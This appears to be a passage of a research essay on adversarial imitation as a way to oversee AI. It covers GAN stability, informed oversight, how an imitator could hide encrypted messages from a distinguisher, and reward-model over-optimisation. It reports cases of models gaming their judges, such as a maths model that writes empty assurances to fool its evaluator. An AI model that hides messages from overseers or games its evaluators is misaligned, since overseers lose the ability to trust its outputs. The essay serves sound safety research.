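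The writer Gwern disagrees in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, arguing that researchers gave up on GANs mostly by historical accident, because the people who knew how to scale them up moved on to other topics and later researchers preferred newer methods. Gwern argues that the evidence of instability came from old, small models and that the problem fades with more data.

Gwern's best evidence is a less famous result from the BigGAN paper. Brock and colleagues also trained on 292 million images from Google's JFT-300M collection, and those runs stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps without the heavy penalties that ImageNet had required. They concluded, more cautiously than Gwern, that larger datasets "may partially alleviate" the problem. Gwern and the group Tensorfork later combined several collections into about 110 million images and trained two kinds of GAN on them. Neither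 became unstable, but one produced mostly shapeless blobs, and a bug held back the other, which was far from finished when the group stopped. Gwern also asked researchers for examples of large GANs that had failed and received none.

Later experiments suggest that extra data alone won't keep a larger model stable. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that simply enlarging StyleGAN2, a popular GAN, made training unstable. Adding attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other, often made training collapse. After redesigning both networks and tuning them carefully, they trained a stable model with a billion parameters on billions of web images. It could produce an image in 0.13 seconds because a GAN needs only one pass through its network.

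Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, identified one reason larger models fail. At the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, a wider network's output changes more at each step. The generator and discriminator then change too fast to adapt to each other. When Hyun and colleagues made the learning rate inversely proportional to the width, all four sizes of their model trained reliably. A larger model diverged when they gave it the learning rate meant for a smaller one.

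Their images also improved predictably with more computing power. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images and is lower when the two match better. According to their fitted curve, doubling the training compute reduces the FID by about 27%. Enlarging the distinguisher helped more than enlarging the generator. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 passes through the data, while the best comparable one-step diffusion-type model took 240 passes to reach 3.43. Their model also covered slightly more of the variety in the real images.

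Gwern was right that GANs could grow much larger, and Goldstein that they would need special care. The evidence that more data alone fixes the training problems is weaker, because it comes from a few runs that nobody checked for missing modes. That fix would also be of limited use for Christiano's scheme, because an operator who has to keep adjusting to the machine can't provide 292 million examples, and with fewer examples the distinguisher is more likely to memorise them.

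### Steadier losses and rewards

Huang and colleagues set out to show that a GAN can be stable without many special tricks. Their model, R3GAN, changes the loss so that the distinguisher scores each generated image relative to a real one. This keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can no longer succeed by moving all its images across one boundary. They also apply gradient penalties to real and generated images.

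They tested each part on images that combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. Training soon diverged with a penalty on real images only. It was stable with both penalties and the standard loss, but the generator produced only 693 of the combinations. With both penalties and the new loss, it produced all 1,000. Each combination made up 0.1% of the data, so a generator won't necessarily miss a behaviour just because it is rare. On larger collections of photographs, R3GAN covered more of the variety than earlier GANs, but on one of them it covered slightly less than many diffusion models.

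It is less clear that this would help the imitator that never asks permission. An image can change gradually from one digit to another, guided by the distinguisher's slope. But the imitator either asks or doesn't, so it has to try asking before training can reward it for doing so. *FAIL* (2026), which applies adversarial imitation to an image generator related to diffusion models, includes a step that could avoid this problem. It trains the generator on expert examples as well as its own outputs, and treats the expert examples as perfect attempts. Training an assistant this way would reward the requests in the human's examples, even if the assistant had never made one itself.

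Adversarial training has also been used within diffusion models to reduce the number of steps. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on small photographs, the diffusion model DDPM took 1,000 steps to make an image and had an FID of 3.21. A hybrid called DDGAN, which trains the steps against a distinguisher, took 4 steps and had an FID of 3.75. DDGAN also produced all 1,000 digit combinations, so adversarial training can avoid losing modes when combined with another method.

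In adversarial imitation, much of the recent work concerns how to turn the distinguisher's output into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose reward formulas and tested 200 of them by training a player for a simple video game. The best formula became the basis of a method called DAIL:

reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

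Here x is the distinguisher's estimate of log(p/q). Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions that level off at both ends, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. GAIL's reward has no upper limit:

| Behaviour | GAIL's reward | DAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 times less likely from the human than from the imitator | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Equally likely from both | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 7.4 times more likely from the human | 2.127 | 0.865 |
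| Only the human does it | unlimited | 1 |

Chirra and colleagues think DAIL is more stable than GAIL because it gives almost no reward for behaviour that is close to random, while GAIL still gives a small one. In the game used for the search, DAIL scored 12.5% higher than GAIL. It also did better on average in simulated movement tasks and two other games. But when they tested both with four constraints on the distinguisher and with no constraint, DAIL beat GAIL in only three of the five cases. DAIL's formula has no theoretical guarantee, and its upper limit reduces the reward for trying a behaviour that the imitator has dropped.

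When rewards are usually negative, an imitator can lose less by ending the task early, for example by falling over, so Zhang and colleagues kept their rewards at or above zero. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trains a full-sized humanoid to sprint and turn sharply, does the same. It also gives each skill its own distinguisher, so that the robot can't earn a reward by performing a different skill from the one commanded. A developer could protect asking permission by giving it its own distinguisher too, but only after recognising it as a separate skill.

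Even stable training can produce a poor imitator. In the table game of *KlaskTron-IL*, GAIL's distinguisher was right 55–60% of the time and showed no sign of instability, yet the imitator played badly. The distinguisher had learned that the expert usually stayed close to the ball, and its score fell steadily as the distance grew. But the differences in score were small, and the imitator never learned to follow the ball.

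## What a distinguisher cannot detect

In the best case, training doesn't cycle or collapse, and the distinguisher's accuracy falls to 50%. The imitator may be a perfect copy of the human, or it may differ in ways that the distinguisher cannot detect. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and by how much. If the distinguisher is less smart, the imitator could do very unhuman things that are too subtle for it to notice.

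### Easy to do and hard to detect

Sometimes a better distinguisher is enough to fix the problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) gives the example of a distinguisher that can judge grammar but not content. An imitator trained against it learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. A distinguisher that could also judge the content would correct this.

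A more intelligent distinguisher helps much less in an example from Arbital. A human always produces photographs of cat drawings. The imitator does too, but it hides messages in its photographs, a practice called steganography. If the distinguisher cannot detect the messages, the imitator passes as human.

Taylor and colleagues explained how this could happen even with a very intelligent distinguisher. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. To everyone else, the encrypted message looks random. If the last digits of each pixel's brightness in an innocent picture are also random, the distinguisher cannot tell when an encrypted message has replaced them. In real photographs those digits are not perfectly random, so crude hiding often leaves traces, but most human work does contain some random variation.

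Detecting a hidden message can take much more computation than embedding it. The MIRI talk suggested that the time needed to embed a message might grow only polynomially, while the time needed to detect it grows exponentially. For instance, doubling the length of a secret key from 128 to 256 bits adds modestly to the work of encrypting a message, but it squares the number of keys an attacker would have to try.

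Arbital's *Informed oversight* reduces the problem to a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits, is a standard example. Suppose an overseer wants strings made by applying SHA-256 to an input that begins with 111. The machine hands over a string, and the overseer has to decide whether it was made that way. The machine has the answer because it chose the input, but the overseer sees only the string. If the rest of the input is 125 random bits, the only known general method is to try inputs until one fits, and there are 2^125 of them. Even if the overseer were a million times faster than the machine, trying them all would take it about as long as the machine would need to try 2^105.

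Christiano's example is plagiarism. A machine with access to a large library has to write an original analysis of some topic. It could copy a passage and reword it enough to defeat a text search. A person who compared the two texts would see the copying but, unlike the machine, would first have to find out which book the passage came from.

Christiano called the general problem informed oversight. In Arbital's formal version, an agent A produces some work y, and a stronger agent B gives it a reward B(y). B wants A to do its best by some standard U. This works if B(y) estimates U(y) as well as A could using everything A knows. But A may have thought of things while producing y that never occurred to B, even though B is smarter in general. For the same reason, Eva may not be able to judge Arthur's work even if the two are roughly equal in ability, as Christiano recommended.

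Training can also make hidden faults a larger share of those that remain. Suppose an untrained imitator has a visible fault in 10% of its outputs and a hidden one in 1%. If training against a distinguisher cuts the visible faults to 0.1% of outputs but leaves the hidden ones unchanged, hidden faults rise from 9% of all faults to 91%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimisation is likely to concentrate the mistakes of AI agents doing safety research among those that human reviewers miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

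How much an imitator can hide depends on how much the human's own work varies. A Sudoku has only one correct solution, so an imitator can't hide a message in it. If a human chooses equally often among 1,024 ways of wording a reply, an imitator could convey 10 bits through its choice of wording while still using each version as often as the human does. In Christiano's game, the operator could limit such messages by always using a fixed format, or by setting the last digits of every pixel to zero. This would be easy for a picture or a form, but not for an essay, where fixing every choice of word in advance would leave the writer nothing to decide.

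### How much a limited distinguisher can miss

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the game ends in a perfect copy assumes a distinguisher with unlimited power. Two later results describe what can happen when the distinguisher's power is limited.

Consider an imitator that has memorised N pieces of the human's work and repeats one of them at random each time. Any single distinguisher will find about as many "human-looking" pieces among the N as in the human's work generally, provided N is large. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two proportions differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²) when the N pieces are a random sample. With M possible distinguishers, the chance that any of them finds a larger difference is at most M times that. So there is a set of N pieces that fools all of them to within ε whenever

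N > ln(2M) / (2ε²)

There are 2^16,000 possible distinguishers with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, and for ε = 0.05 the formula gives about 2.2 million pieces. No distinguisher of this kind can then exceed 52.5% accuracy. But the human might be able to write vastly more than 2.2 million different things, in which case the total variation distance is close to 1 and a distinguisher of unlimited power would almost always be right.

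Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this for neural networks in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets*. The number of memorised examples an imitator needs to fool a distinguisher grows only slightly faster than the number of weights in the distinguisher, so fooling a distinguisher ten times larger takes a little over ten times as many examples.

No single output from the imitator in this argument is dangerous, because each is genuine human work, but the outputs lack variety. The imitator would also fail if it had to answer new questions, since a memorised answer would rarely fit. The result assumes that the distinguisher sees one output at a time. A batch of about 1,750 outputs from the imitator with 2.2 million examples has an even chance of containing a repeat, so a distinguisher that could compare outputs would have a much better test.

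Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, proved a stronger result, but it depends on a cryptographic assumption about pseudorandom generators. These generators stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers learned to build them from one-way functions.

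Suppose the human writes down 1,000 random bits, while the imitator draws 100 random bits and stretches them to 1,000 with a pseudorandom generator. The imitator can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^1,000 possible strings, so it can never produce almost all of the strings the human could write. A distinguisher with unlimited time could list all the imitator's strings, check whether a given string is on the list, and be right almost every time. But if the generator is secure, no efficient distinguisher can do much better than guessing.

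Chen and colleagues needed generators that are also local, meaning that each bit of the output depends on a small, fixed number of seed bits however long the seed is. Neural networks with few layers can compute these. Assuming that such generators exist, Chen and colleagues proved that for a wide range of target distributions there is an imitator with three properties:

- It is a network of fixed depth, and its size is polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than some power of the seed's length.
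- Its outputs remain far from the target, as measured by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the outputs to make the two distributions match.
- No distinguisher network of polynomial size can tell it from the target, provided the distinguisher's output doesn't change too steeply with its input. As the outputs get longer, any such distinguisher's advantage shrinks faster than any power of their length.

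The distinguisher can fail to tell the imitator's output from the target even when it is much deeper and larger than the imitator. Another network of fixed depth and polynomial size produces the target exactly, so the target is not too hard to copy. Chen and colleagues concluded that fooling every distinguisher of practical size is probably not enough to show that an imitator has learned the distribution.

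They also built an imitator from a well-known candidate for a local generator, proposed by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich, and trained a neural network to tell its output from random bits. The network failed to learn the difference. They acknowledged that their training might have missed a better distinguisher.

The theorem shows that such an imitator exists, but not that training would produce one. There is no obvious reason why training a network to copy a person would give it a cryptographic mechanism. The theorem still rules out a general guarantee that an imitator is a close copy whenever the distinguisher can't tell it from the person. Inferring a close copy therefore requires a further argument about which imitators training is likely to find.

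It would also be very hard to prove without assumptions that a particular imitator fools its distinguishers. Chen and colleagues showed that such a proof for some generators, even against quite small distinguishers with few layers, would settle a major then-open question about the power of simple circuits.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science, turned out to be false in October 2026, which raises the question of whether Chen and colleagues' assumption is still credible. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with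 an algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. OpenAI also published a refutation that month.

The result does affect local generators. Each bit of a local generator's output is a condition on a few bits of the seed, so deciding whether any seed could have produced a given string is a satisfiability problem with one variable for each seed bit. A distinguisher that could solve this problem would guess "imitator" whenever a matching seed exists, and would almost always be right. OpenAI's algorithm handles conditions on any fixed number of variables, so it can solve the problem, and thus break a local generator, in subexponential rather than exponential time.

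But Chen and colleagues assumed only that no distinguisher of polynomial size can break the generator, and subexponential time can be far longer than polynomial time. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than any exponential, but for a 10,000-bit seed it is 2^100, or about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^12 for the polynomial n³. The refutation therefore does not invalidate their theorem. Neither company's algorithm is a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, which would break every local generator.

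It makes no practical difference either. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The refutation may still justify less confidence in assumptions of this kind. The evidence for Goldreich's candidate is that several large families of algorithms provably cannot break it, but a new algorithm might not belong to any of them. If local generators did not exist, an imitator with more layers could use an ordinary pseudorandom generator in the same way. The general worry would disappear only if efficient algorithms could break ordinary generators too.

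### What image generators have hidden

CycleGAN, a system from 2017, showed that a network can learn to hide information without anyone intending it. The system translates between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, using one generator for each direction. Distinguishers check that the results look like real maps and real photographs. Training also rewards the generators for turning a photograph into a map and then recovering the original photograph from that map.

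When CycleGAN turned a photograph into a street map and back, it recovered details that did not appear in the map. Clark (2017) reported in *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, that researchers with Google had found the network encoding extra information about the original photograph in the images it generated. Casey Chu and colleagues, who did the work, described the encoding as a nearly invisible pattern of fine detail. The maps passed for real ones even though they contained much of the information in the photograph.

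The reward for the round trip created the pressure to hide something. A distinguisher by itself gives an imitator no reason to add a hidden message, since a picture with one scores the same as a picture without. This counts in favour of Christiano's version, which rewards Arthur only for passing as Hugh. Many practical methods also reward performance on the task itself, which may give an imitator a use for information that the distinguisher can't see.

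CycleGAN's second generator, an ordinary network trained on the same images, could decode the messages, so they were not hidden in the cryptographic sense. A distinguisher of similar size could presumably have learned to detect them too, given the right training. But a test of only whether a map is realistic may miss information that another network of the same power can easily decode.

In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) measured how much distinguishers overlook in this way. They trained a group of StyleGAN2 generators on photographs of faces, each with its own distinguisher as usual. Then they trained separate classifiers to tell the finished generators' images from real photographs, and tested these classifiers on images from generators not used in the classifiers' training. The classifiers caught 99.3%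 of the generated images. The generators' images all had similar flaws, which training against their own distinguishers had not removed.

They then repeated the process four times. In each round, they trained new generators from scratch to fool both their own distinguishers and one frozen classifier from every earlier round. Afterwards, they trained new classifiers on the new generators.

| Round | Images caught by that round's new classifiers | Images caught by classifiers from round 1 | FID (lower is better) |
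|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 36.98 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 2.8% | 36.62 |
| 3 | 95.7% | 3.7% | 36.67 |
| 4 | 93.1% | 4.7% | 36.39 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 5.3% | 36.83 |

The old classifiers became almost useless, but new classifiers of the same design still caught most of the images. The generators had replaced one set of flaws with another, and separately trained generators had mostly made the same change. The images fooled more classifiers but were still about as far from real ones as before, as measured by FID.

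All the classifiers recognised at least 95% of real photographs, so the new classifiers in the fifth round had an overall accuracy of at least 90%, and the total variation distance between real and generated images was at least 0.8. Anyone who relied on the classifiers from the first four rounds would have thought the generators were close to perfect.

The fall from 99.3% to 85.8% was measured on generators that the classifiers had not seen. Pathak and Dufour suggest that the generators had begun to develop different flaws from one another. If so, a classifier trained on some of them would recognise the others less well even if each had as many flaws as before, and the fall is not necessarily progress towards images that nobody can detect.

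The classifier's design also affected which generated images it caught. When generators were trained to fool a ResNet-50 classifier, other ResNet-50s caught only 5% of their images, while Inception-v3, a different design, caught 51%. When generators were trained to fool Inception-v3, ResNet-50 caught 74%. A developer could therefore learn more by testing an imitator with a distinguisher of a different design than with a fresh copy of the one used in training.

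The results were different in a much simpler setting. Small generators trained on handwritten digits could fool the classifier they trained against, but not a separately trained one, and their images got worse as Pathak and Dufour increased the pressure. These generators may have lacked the capacity to find a new set of flaws. If so, stronger imitators will be better at evading a given distinguisher without becoming more humanlike.

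### Showing the distinguisher how the work was done

If the imitator knows things the overseer does not, an obvious remedy is to share them. Arbital considers letting the overseer see the imitator's thought processes as well as its output. In the one-way function example, the overseer would see the input the imitator used and could check it in an instant. Similarly, it may be hard to tell whether a few correct-looking digits in a partly completed Sudoku belong to any full solution, but it is easy if the imitator also shows the solution it took them from.

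For this to work, the overseer has to understand how the machine represents its thoughts. Arbital counts this requirement as a serious drawback because it ties the method to a particular design. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the techniques then available for interpreting neural networks and judged that none dealt with a highly capable system that might try to mislead its overseers. Written reasoning is easier to read than a network's internal activity, but a machine could leave out what the overseer needs to know.

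In adversarial imitation, a distinguisher that received the imitator's activations would recognise the machine at once, whatever the quality of its work, because a human has no network activations. Training would then give the imitator no incentive to improve. Developers could ask the human to write out reasoning in the same form as the machine's, as Christiano suggested for individual moves in a game. Or they could leave the activations out of the comparison and use them in a separate check for concealment, but then the system would no longer be trained only to pass for human.

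Christiano also suggested having the machine produce a report along with its work. In the plagiarism example, the report might list every book that the essay copies from or refers to. Taylor and colleagues explain that training would have to reward an informative report even when it lowered the essay's score. They did not know what form the report should take in general. A list of books exposes plagiarism but not a hidden message, and someone would have to think of each possible offence to ask about it. A commenter on Arbital's page also warns that if the same machine chooses the work and is rewarded for how informative the report is, it may choose work that gives it a lot to report.

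### Letting the distinguisher hear arguments

The distinguisher could also receive arguments about the work before it guesses. Jessica Taylor wrote about this in a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, *Generative adversarial models, informed by arguments*.

How much arguments can help depends on what they have to prove. According to the comment on Arbital, a machine can easily prove that it solved the Sudoku, or that its string came from the right kind of input, by showing the solution or the input. An honest machine would do so, and an overseer can give a low reward to any machine that doesn't. But there is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message. A short proof can only show that it does contain one, for example by giving the key that reveals it, and a machine that has hidden a message has no reason to provide the key.

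Arbital illustrates this with a second example that uses a one-way function. The overseer wants a string that the function does not produce from an input beginning with 111. A machine that chose its string at random has done what the overseer asked but cannot prove it, while a machine that broke the rule knows the input that would expose it. Requiring the machine to generate its string by a provably random method would solve this case, but Arbital doubts that the idea extends to very different tasks.

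So the distinguisher needs someone else to argue that the work is bad. A second model could earn a reward for each fault it proves. It could find a plagiarised book more quickly than the distinguisher because it could spend all its time searching, and the distinguisher would then only have to compare two texts. It would not help with encryption unless it could obtain the key, because otherwise it would face the same search as the distinguisher. Access to the imitator's memory might help, but would again raise the problem of understanding another system's thoughts. Most real tasks will also have plausible arguments on both sides and no proof to decide between them.

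### Advice that works once in a while

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposed a method that does not need to catch most violations. The overseer receives a randomly chosen piece of advice, which only occasionally exposes a violation. When it does, the machine gets a penalty large enough to make up for all the times it would have escaped detection. Saunders cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishment must be more severe when it is less certain.

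In the plagiarism example, the advice is a random selection of books from the library. Suppose the library has 1,000 books, the overseer reads one of them with each essay, and a successful essay earns 1 point. An essay copied from a single book has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exposed. If the penalty is P, the average reward for copying is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × P

which is negative for any penalty over 999. A machine that understands the arrangement will write its own essay, even though the overseer would miss 99.9% of copied ones.

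Saunders assumed that some possible advice would always expose the violation, and that the machine has an accurate model of how the rewards work. The second assumption may not hold in real training, because a system that learns from rewards has to encounter the penalty to learn about it. With a penalty of 999, it would need about 100,000 copied essays to estimate the average reward for copying to within about 0.1 points, and with a million books and a proportionally larger penalty, it would need about 100 million.

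Such large penalties also require false alarms to be much rarer than the detections that the scheme relies on. If the overseer wrongly condemned one honest essay in 1,000, honest work would earn no more on average than plagiarism did at that penalty. Saunders noted that if the advice can be any string of text, some strings might persuade the overseer that safe actions are forbidden.

For encrypted messages, the advice could be a guess at the private key. Saunders's first assumption would then hold, because some guess would be right, but with a 128-bit key the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10^38, so no training run would ever include a penalty. Saunders also considered advice that points the overseer to randomly chosen places in a record of the machine's memory. A machine that encrypts a message has to hold the original somewhere, so the chance of finding it might be one in millions or billions,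 which is far better. The overseer would still have to recognise the message.

The machine may also be unsure whether it is breaking a rule. Saunders describes a machine that can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. Because so many books discuss Shakespeare, the machine might repeat one by accident, so it chooses the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more useful. If the size of the penalty doesn't reflect the true chance of detection, the machine also gains by choosing work whose faults are harder to find. Saunders proposed basing the penalty on a cautious estimate of that chance, which would reduce both effects but not remove them. How to obtain a reliable estimate is one of the problems Saunders left open.

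## How a learner exploits a distinguisher, and what retraining changes

A better distinguisher would catch many of the faults that get past a weaker one, though no practical distinguisher can read a well-encrypted message. An imitator exploits its distinguisher when it raises its score without becoming more like the human in the ways that matter. It can do this through a flaw that a better distinguisher would not have, or through a flaw in how training turns the distinguisher's output into a reward. Mode collapse is a different failure, in which the imitator leaves out some of the human's behaviour, though everything it does may be good work.

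Suppose a company trains an imitator on its support staff's replies. The staff thank customers more often than the imitator does, so the distinguisher learns to treat thanks as a sign of a human. The imitator can then raise its score by thanking every customer, even if its advice is wrong. After retraining, the distinguisher treats constant thanks as a sign of the machine. The imitator then has to improve its advice or find another flaw in the distinguisher, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

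### Judging by irrelevant features

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using 100 demonstrations by people steering the arm. The arm earned a point for each step with the block in the air, up to 200. A version of GAIL scored about 165. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the table, its score fell to about 30.

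The distinguisher had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. It treated any other arrangement as a sign of the robot, whatever the arm did. When Żołna and colleagues showed it 25 human demonstrations it had not trained on, it classified them as the robot's too.

The robot could not choose where the blocks started, so it could not exploit this feature, and it learned very little from the distinguisher's score. An imitator that can control the irrelevant feature, like the one that thanks every customer, can raise its score by copying that feature.

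The problem also gets worse as the imitator improves. The distinguisher can identify a clumsy arm by its movements, but once the arm moves like the human, only irrelevant differences remain. The distinguisher then relies on those, and good movements stop earning a higher reward.

To address the problem, the researchers used the first ten frames of each human and robot attempt. Neither the human nor the robot has done anything useful by then, so any difference between those frames is irrelevant to the task. Whenever the distinguisher classified at least half of them correctly, training pushed it to do worse on them. With this change, the robot scored about 180 with the extra blocks on the table.

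*SeMAIL* (2023) describes a way to remove irrelevant information from the distinguisher's input. In one test, a simulated cheetah ran in front of different background videos for the expert and the learner. A distinguisher that received the whole image assigned almost zero probability to the learner being the expert. One that received only the cheetah's body assigned a probability close to one half, so the learner could still improve its score by running better. But if a household robot's distinguisher receives only the arm and the cup being fetched, it will not detect a glass that the arm knocks over on the way.

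Christiano's scheme of random checks partly protects against these shortcuts. The operator and the machine respond to the same situation, so the distinguisher cannot tell them apart by where the blocks started. Żołna and colleagues similarly started the robot's training attempts from the arrangements in the human demonstrations, and the same version of GAIL did much better.

### Rewards that favour delay

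The formula that turns the distinguisher's output into a reward can favour the wrong behaviour even when the distinguisher judges every step correctly. GAIL's reward for each step is −ln(1 − D), where D is the distinguisher's estimate of the probability that the human took that step. If D is 0.5 for every step, each step earns 0.69, so an imitator that finishes a task in 10 steps earns 6.9, while one that idles for 100 steps earns 69. The idling imitator would earn less only if D for its idle steps were below about 7%.

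Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, gave an example with a start, a halfway point and a goal. The expert reaches the goal in two steps. Another policy reaches the halfway point, goes back to the start once, and then finishes, which takes four steps. A perfect distinguisher gives these scores:

| Step | Distinguisher's score | Reward | Times taken by the expert | Times taken by the other policy |
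|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway point | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| Halfway point back to start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway point to goal | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Total reward | | | 1.79 | 2.48 |

The distinguisher gives the step back the lowest possible score, but turning back still increases the policy's total reward because it lets the policy repeat the first step. Retraining the distinguisher does not help, because the first step makes up half of the policy's steps however often it turns back, and half of the expert's steps too. The first step's score therefore stays at 0.5, and every extra loop adds another 0.69 to the total reward. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards slightly less, but at the common rate of 1% per step, the direct route would give more total reward only if finishing earned more than about 50 times as much as the first step.

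Rewards of ln D are never positive, so they favour ending the task early instead.

In some tasks the bias happens to help. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop without falling over, using a distinguisher that had learned nothing and always output 0.5. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than behavioural cloning, because it earned a reward for every step it stayed upright. Some of GAIL's good results in tasks like this may therefore come from the reward formula rather than from what the distinguisher learned.

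The solution was to treat the end of a task as a continuing state that the distinguisher also scores. In the 100-step example, a human who finishes in 10 steps spends the other 90 in the finished state. An imitator that idles never reaches that state, so the distinguisher learns that it indicates a human. A perfect copy now earns 0.69 in each of the 100 steps, as much as the idler did before, so finishing no longer reduces its total reward.

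The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach for or push a block, using human demonstrations given in virtual reality. The arm failed completely with GAIL's usual reward and 600 demonstrations, but it learned quickly when the distinguisher also scored the finished state.

### Optimising against a frozen judge

The best measurements of exploitation come from reward models, which learn from people's preferences how to score answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model trains against a fixed reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, a large "gold" reward model replaced people in choosing between pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised answers against a small reward model and checked how the gold model scored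 them.

At first both scores rose. After a while the gold score peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one, these formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the reward model's size. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, return to its starting level at d = 4 and then keep falling.

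Gao and colleagues thought that β mainly measures errors on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model might learn to reward length and keep doing so when answers have become far too long. They linked α to the effect of random error in the scores. Choosing the highest-scoring answers also selects those that the reward model happened to overrate, so the real gain is smaller than the score suggests.

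In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems without an answer key. An evaluator read each solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log of the probability it gave to "Yes". The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but the accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to exploit the evaluator by writing empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

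In this run the evaluator was the model itself, with its latest weights, so it changed throughout training, but nothing in the training taught it to judge better. Accuracy also peaked and then fell with frozen evaluators from two other model families. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model being trained found phrases that most of the four accepted.

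### The dispute over retraining

In an online debate with Gwern about whether large GANs are stable, the computer scientist Boaz Barak raised a more general concern. When one model supervises another and both are learning, they can drift together until the supervisor approves outputs that people would not consider good. Barak gave over-optimisation of reward models as an example of what can go wrong with a learned judge. Optimising against an approximate measure tends to find the extreme cases where the approximation fails.

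One of the researchers behind the over-optimisation study replied that the comparison with GANs was imperfect because the study's reward models had learned only from the original language model's answers, whereas a GAN's distinguisher keeps training on new outputs. This continued training should reduce over-optimisation, particularly the part that β measures.

The study itself includes a rough prediction. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain under reinforcement learning becomes

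d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k and does not change α. Because of the logarithm, going from 4 stages to 16 adds only as much as going from 1 to 4. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same throughout, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

Barak's concern applies less to an ordinary GAN than to a model that judges itself. A GAN's distinguisher always has to recognise the same human examples, so it would do worse at its task if it began to score bad outputs above good ones. The evaluator in the maths experiment had no such constraint. Christiano's version is in between, because the operator's behaviour also changes during training but the operator must always do the task.

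### What happened when researchers retrained the judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining with small language models, using a larger reward model in place of people to supply the preferences. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it.

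Retraining reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the language model moved far from its starting point, but in later rounds it stayed positive. The gap between the two scores narrowed with each round. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

Training each reward model on the preferences from every round so far gave the best results, which fits Christiano's advice that the distinguisher should remember the imitator's old strategies. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable, but a language model that had already learned to exploit its reward model often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A developer who notices exploitation late may therefore have to discard the imitator as well as retrain the distinguisher.

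Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, came closer to testing Barak's concern. They trained a video generator against a judge that compared its videos with real ones. One of their measures was the share of test videos with clear movement:

| Judge and target | Videos with movement | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 67.9 |
| Frozen judge, after 1,000 steps | 28% | 64.2 |
| Retrained judge with a fixed target score, at its best | 84–90% | 62.7–63.8 |
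| The same runs at the end | 17–19% | 57.6–62.1 |
| Retrained judge with real videos as the target, after 600 steps | 87% | 64.4 |

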